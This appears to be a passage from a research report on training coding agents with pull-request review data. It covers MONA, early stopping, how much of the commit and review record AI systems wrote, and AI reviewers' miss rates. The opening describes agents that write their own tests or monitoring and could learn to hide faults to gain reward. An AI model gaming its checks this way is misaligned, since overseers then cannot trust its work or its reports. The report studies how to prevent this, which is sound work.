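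The MONA method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be. The model then gains nothing by writing tests that make the next step easier. Models trained this way earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The benefit can disappear if the overseer's approval depends on what happened later, because influencing the outcome can then raise the model's reward again. A late penalty creates this dependence, so an agent that also writes the project's tests or monitoring could learn to hide its faults.

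MONA doesn't address the case where an individual patch only looks correct, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems because it may reduce performance somewhat. For pull requests, a more modest lesson is that tests an agent wrote itself shouldn't determine its reward.

### Limits on optimization

A developer can also limit how far training changes the model. The penalty for drifting from the starting model, used in several of the methods above, does this throughout training, but stopping early is simpler. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on the unaudited SWE-Gym tasks, success on a separate set of development tasks peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80. With audited tasks, it ended at 53.0%. This shows that more training on flawed rewards can make a model worse, though it doesn't directly test training on undeserved approvals, because the audit mainly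 removed tests that rejected correct fixes.

The researchers needed results from tasks outside the training set to know when to stop. The approval rate can't show this because it would keep rising in both columns of the table. Cursor's check before each release serves a similar purpose if its evaluations cover faults that users tend to miss.

Any such limit may need revising as models improve. The Qwen team at Alibaba studied several rewards for coding agents, including one based on users' responses, and concluded in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward stays effective as the model becomes more capable. In code review, reviewers whose habits haven't changed may catch a smaller share of a newer agent's faults.

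## AI-written comments and fixes in the review record

AI models now do some of the reviewing and much of the fixing, so a comment or fix-up commit on an agent's pull request may not come from a human. A developer who labels all such feedback "human" may train a model on its own mistakes, or on those of a similar model.

### Who writes the commits

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) measured how many of the commits in 3,940 merged PRs by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code came from the agents. They classified each commit by its account name and by markers in its message. Agents wrote an average of 78.8% of the commits in each PR, and all of the commits in 54.1% of the PRs.

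These figures include the agent's first version, so they don't give the agent's share of fix-up commits. Suppose the agent wrote four of a PR's five commits, including the first, and a person wrote the other. The agent then wrote 80% of all the commits and 75% of the later ones. A dataset builder who treated the four later commits as human corrections would be wrong about three of them.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also report an average of 87.4%, but for a different set of PRs. Their average covers 123 agent-opened PRs that repaired a fault in an earlier, merged PR. In places the paper describes the figure as the share of commits added between a PR's first version and its merge, but its method counts every commit in the later PR. So neither average shows how often agents write fix-up commits.

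A developer who pairs a merged patch with the PR that later fixed it could mislabel an agent's repair as a human correction. Of 263 such fixes to agents' merged work, the same agent opened 69.6%, people 27.4%, and other agents or bots the rest. It isn't clear why people leave so many repairs to agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes a lack of evidence about when reviewers consider an automated repair appropriate, particularly if an AI also wrote the original code.

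The commit shares are lower bounds because the method counts unsigned commits as human. They also leave out Codex, which opened 2,834 of the 6,774 merged PRs in the full sample. Codex commits under the developer's own GitHub login, and fewer than 2% of its commits carry any mark. If Codex writes the buggy `get_timeout` and then repairs it at the developer's request, the repair looks like the developer's work. The earlier finding that developers added commits to 24% of accepted agent PRs has the same weakness.

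### Comments from AI reviewers

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code in 300 GitHub projects. AI reviewers started 55.7% of them. The researchers chose projects in which AI had reviewed at least 100 PRs, so that share isn't typical of GitHub. Over 95% of the AI comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect, while people also asked questions and explained things.

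Projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did. The AI suggestions may have been worse, but code authors may also find a bot easier to ignore than a colleague. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended with the first comment.

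Only 928 of the conversations began with an AI reviewer commenting on an agent's pull request. In 872 of those, the agent commented on its own code. If it then fixes the problem, the record contains a comment-patch pair in which the same system wrote the faulty code, the comment and the fix.

In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to sort and rate 7,416 comments by 29 bots, all on agent PRs. More than half fell outside the usual subjects of review, and these were mainly about configuration. Only 14.0% concerned bug fixes, so a dataset of every bot comment would include a lot of text that isn't criticism of the code.

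The average comment scored 6.9 out of 10 for relevance, and scores tended to be lower on PRs with more bot comments (a correlation of −0.20). Relevance had a very weak negative correlation with merging (−0.09). This may be because relevant comments are more likely to point to real problems. If so, keeping only comments from merged PRs would slightly favor less relevant ones.

### Which AI comments people resolve

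*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 54,713 comments by three AI agents in popular Python projects. It excludes two other agents because they wrote only 78 of the 54,791 comments collected.

| Agent | Comments | Threads marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

The paper's abstract presents the 72.9% as Copilot's share of all resolved comments, but it is the share of Copilot's own comments that people or agents resolved. (The paper also says that the PRs date from no later than December 2023, which must be a mistake, since it dates the newest of the five agents to December 2024.)

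The resolution rates are much higher than the 16.6% adoption rate that Zhong and colleagues found, partly because resolving a thread takes one click, whereas adopting a suggestion means putting it into the code. The studies also cover different projects and agents, so the gap can't show how many resolved threads led to no change.

The best predictor of resolution was a suggested edit that the author could apply directly. People acted on 75.5% of the comments that had one and 64.6% of those that didn't. With other features held constant, a suggested edit multiplied the odds of action by 1.62. Length and clarity had very small effects. All the features together predicted the outcome with an AUC of only 0.58, so whether people resolve a comment depends mostly on things other than how the AI wrote it. Training a model to write comments that people resolve might mainly teach it to attach edits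 that are easy to accept.

The "resolved" label also doesn't reliably show whether a developer accepted a comment. AI agents had resolved about 1,600 threads themselves, and Cynthia and colleagues excluded these when they measured what people found useful. They then read 470 unresolved threads with replies. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67, the developer explained that the comment was wrong.

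Developers' replies disputing an AI's comments may be better training data than the comments themselves, because a person is correcting the reviewer's mistake. One developer replied that the code four lines above already handled the problem. But only about 7% of the unresolved comments had any reply.

### AI drafts under a person's name

These studies identify AI reviewers by their account names, so they miss AI-written text that people post themselves. In *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) gave 59 reviewers at Mozilla and Ubisoft a tool called RevMate, which used GPT-4o, now an old model, to draft comments that the reviewers could post, edit or ignore.

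At Ubisoft, reviewers accepted 85 AI-drafted comments and posted them under their own names, 55 of them unchanged. A filter based on account names would keep all 85 as human-written. Mozilla required accepted drafts to be posted from a separate account named "RevMate", so the same filter would remove all 34 of them, including the 7 that reviewers had edited.

The later history of a review comment at Ubisoft wouldn't show whether AI drafted it. Later revisions changed the code around 74% of accepted AI drafts and 73% of comments written by people. The AI drafts got fewer replies (23% against 34%), but that difference isn't enough to identify the origin of a particular comment.

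AI can also influence a comment without writing any of it. Reviewers at the two companies declined to post 133 of GPT-4o's drafts but marked them as useful tips for themselves. If one of those tips led a reviewer to write her own comment, the idea would have come partly from GPT-4o. AI can also affect the wording, as when Google's reviewers rephrased comments to get the edit they wanted from the company's assistant.

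An accepted draft still reflects some human judgment, because reviewers posted only 119 of the 1,603 drafts in the analysis (7%). They accepted about 18% of drafts about restructuring code and about 5% of those about functional problems. A model trained on the accepted drafts would therefore learn GPT-4o's wording along with the reviewers' choice of topics. "Model-written, human-approved" would be a more accurate label for these drafts than "human" or "AI".

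### How often AI reviewers miss a fault

When no person chooses among AI reviews, their quality depends on the model. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 agent-written patches for Django. The models could read the code and run tests. All the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but stricter tests and a recheck of the labels identified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The table shows the results at three settings for how much work a model does before it answers.

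| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6% to 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6% to 20% |

Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, wrote the paper's analysis scripts, computed its statistics and drafted its text. Shen develops Trust My Bot, the tool whose AI review step motivated the study, and Zhang belongs to the same project. In the paper's favor, the researchers registered the plan for the Opus experiment in advance and published the review data. The conclusion that no setting is a strong safeguard also doesn't obviously promote the tool.

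The labels are a bigger problem. Opus judged that the original issue required the behavior checked by the failing test for only 6 of the 55 patches labeled wrong. It judged that the issue did not require that behavior for 32 others, so accepting those patches may have been reasonable. No person checked these judgments. Without those 32 patches, the data no longer show that more effort helps any of the models catch more wrong patches.

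In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the comments described the fault that made the patch wrong. A dataset that kept only the verdicts would lose those descriptions.

Shen and colleagues also report that Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28, with 21 in common. If their mistakes were independent, they would have shared only about 13. Adding a related model as a second reviewer therefore helps less than the separate error rates suggest. However, overly strict tests could also produce this overlap, because they would mark some correct patches as wrong, and both models would be right to accept those.

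If the labels are correct, an AI reviewer's rejections are more informative than its approvals. The researchers estimate that 16.7% of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. Of 1,000 such patches, 167 would be wrong, and Opus at medium effort would reject 88 of those along with 48 correct ones. A rejection would therefore raise the chance that a patch is wrong from 16.7% to 65%, while an approval would lower it only to about 9%.

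### How a model learns from its own errors

Suppose the timeout function is correct at first and tests explicitly for `None`. An AI reviewer suggests the shorter `cfg.get("timeout") or 30`, much like the "ideal" revision in the CoRAL paper. A person posts the suggestion under her own name, and the author applies it. The record appears to show that two people preferred the buggy version. Preference training on this pair would make the model more likely to write the bug.

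The same problem can arise without a bad suggestion if a model reviews patches by a similar model and the developer trains on the approved patches. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 patches, 100 have a wrong error message and another 100 treat zero as a missing value. The reviewer catches 80% of the wrong messages but only 10% of the mistakes about zero, because it tends to make that mistake itself. It also rejects 5% of the correct patches.

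The reviewer approves 870 patches, including 20 with a wrong message and 90 with a mistake involving zero. The table assumes the next model makes each mistake as often as it appears in the approved patches.

| Per 1,000 patches | First model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong error message | 100 | 23 |
| Zero treated as missing | 100 | 103 |
| All faulty patches | 200 | 126 |
| Faulty patches that the reviewer catches | 90 | 29 |

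Training removes about three quarters of the wrong error messages, but the mistake about zero remains as common as before. The number of faults the reviewer catches falls by two thirds, while the actual number of faults falls by just over a third. A developer who relied on the reviewer to measure progress would overestimate the improvement.

Earlier experiments suggest that model-written training data isn't harmful in itself. Chen and colleagues' model improved when trained on rewrites that a copy of itself had produced using human feedback and that were selected with tests, but not when trained on InstructGPT's feedback and rewrites. In Cao and He's ExecuCritic, a model's criticism helped when test results determined how much weight it received.

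In the successful cases, the model got outside information, either from people or from running the code. These experiments didn't measure what happens when AI comments are recorded as human comments in a dataset. A direct test would train one model on human-written comments and another on the same number of AI-drafted comments on the same patches. No published study seems to have done this.

### Checking AI feedback with tests

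It hardly matters whether a person or an AI wrote a comment about what the code does, because someone can check the claim by running the code. If an AI reviewer says that `get_timeout` turns 0 into 30, for example, a developer can call the function with 0. In Shen and colleagues' study, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch gave either a specific input and its result or a command that the reviewer had run. A developer could turn much of this evidence into tests.

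But running the code doesn't show whether it behaves as the project intended. Of the 27 reviews that rejected a correct patch, 18 described a real defect that the project's official fix also had. In the timeout case, running the code confirms that 0 becomes 30, but only the project's documentation or a maintainer can confirm that 0 was supposed to mean "no timeout".

This suggests that AI reviewers should search for suspicious inputs and people should decide on the correct output. The developer can then keep a comment-patch pair only if the new test fails on the original patch and passes on the corrected one. If the same model chooses the expected output and writes the correction, it may treat 30 as correct in both places, and the test will pass despite the bug.

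AI feedback that has been checked should be most useful for crashes and violations of a written requirement, where people can quickly determine the expected result. It should help least with names and design choices, which tests seldom cover. Tests also miss some functional faults. In the SWE-Gym audit described earlier, at least a quarter of the patches that passed were wrong.

### Filtering by origin

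A developer who wants human feedback can filter the record in several ways.

| Filter | What it removes | What it misses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account names | Comments by known review bots | AI drafts that people post | Someone has to keep the list current |
| Commit signatures | Commits that an agent signs | Nearly all Codex commits, and code from completion tools | A signature doesn't show who wrote which lines |
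| Older data only | Everything from the years when AI tools were common | Code from early completion tools | It contains no corrections of today's agents |
| Origin recorded at the time | Whatever the tools log as AI-written | Text that people paste from elsewhere | It has to be in place before the review |

Signatures work better if the developer also checks other traces, because each agent leaves different ones. For *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in October 2025. They found about 2.1 million matches for Codex's branch names but only 305 for its email address in commits. For Claude Code, they found 2.7 million matches for its main email address and about 21,000 for its branch names. A filter therefore has to check both commits and branches to catch most of both agents' work.

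Robbes and colleagues warn that these traces will change often, and some agents have settings that control how they identify themselves in commits. A branch name applies to a whole PR, so it can show that Codex took part but not who wrote a particular fix. Completion tools, which suggest code as a programmer types, leave practically no trace.

Restricting the data by date avoids most of these problems. GitHub's Copilot began completing code in 2021, so code from before then is safest. Comments from those years can still teach a model what human reviewers ask for. But the patches under review contain people's mistakes, and a developer who wants to correct an agent's typical errors needs reviews of agents' code, which come from the same period when AI-written comments became common.

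Recording the origin at the time of review keeps the recent data usable, and RevMate shows that this is practical. For every draft, it stored the generated text, any edited version, the reviewer's decision and, for many of the drafts that reviewers ignored, a reason. A developer could use that log to separate the 55 unchanged drafts at Ubisoft from the 30 that reviewers edited, and to learn from the ones they turned down.

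A complete record would state separately who wrote the words or code, who approved them, and whether a test confirmed the claim. An AI-drafted comment that a maintainer approved and a test confirmed would then be good training data, provided it was labeled as AI-drafted. Without approval or a test, the same comment would be only a model's suggestion. For old reviews without such a record, the most accurate label for a comment from a human account will often be "origin unknown".
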